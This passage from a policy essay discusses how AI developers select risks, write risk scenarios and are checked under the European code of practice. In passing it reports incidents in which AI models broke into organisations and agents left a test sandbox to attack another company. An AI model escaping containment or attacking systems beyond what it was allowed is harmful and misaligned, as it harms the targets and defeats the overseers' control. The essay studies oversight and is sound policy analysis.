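The argument against selecting risks is that a short list makes the others hard to see, as the fault-tree experiments suggest. Developers also tend to select risks they know how to measure, which favours familiar dangers over new ones. Anthropic's policy had no separate entry for cyber attack in the summer when its models broke into three organisations. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in which the Forum itself acknowledges that frameworks must provide for risks that have not yet emerged.

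It is reasonable for a company to limit expensive work, such as detailed tests and tiers, to selected risks, but much less reasonable to limit the initial search. In a few weeks, a few people can review incidents, interview outside experts and write a paragraph on each of thirty possible risks. The company can then spend its testing budget on the worst four or five and publish its reasons for leaving out the rest. The European code is fairly close to this arrangement, except that companies explain their search to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

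### Could the scenarios become paperwork?

A company could meet the requirement for scenarios with a few pages that its engineers never read. It could write two familiar scenarios for each compulsory risk, rate them "unlikely" and reuse them for the next model. A regulator who only counts scenarios would not distinguish these from scenarios that the company uses in its planning. The oil companies' plans for a spill in Alaska also looked adequate until crews needed them.

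METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework for an imaginary developer might look like, based mainly on the European chapter. This helps companies that have never written one. But if many companies adapt the same example without searching for risks themselves, they will probably overlook the same ones.

Checking is difficult because developers supply most of the information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. The AI Office has taken a step towards this by setting up a consortium to model cyber risks, develop tests and assess models on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini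 to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium will help with only one of the four compulsory risks.

The most useful check would be whether each scenario changed what the developer did. A scenario about a stolen model should lead to a test of the company's security, and a scenario about agents leaving a sandbox should lead to better monitoring of tests. Scenarios are only paperwork if the developer cannot point to any test, safeguard or release decision that they changed.

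After an incident, regulators can check a company's scenarios more strictly. Uuk reports that the Commission's November questions cover how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since the attacks. The Commission could also ask for the scenarios each company had on file in July. If none of OpenAI's scenarios described agents leaving a test to attack another company, its search for pathways was too narrow. If one did, OpenAI would have to explain why it monitored its tests so loosely.
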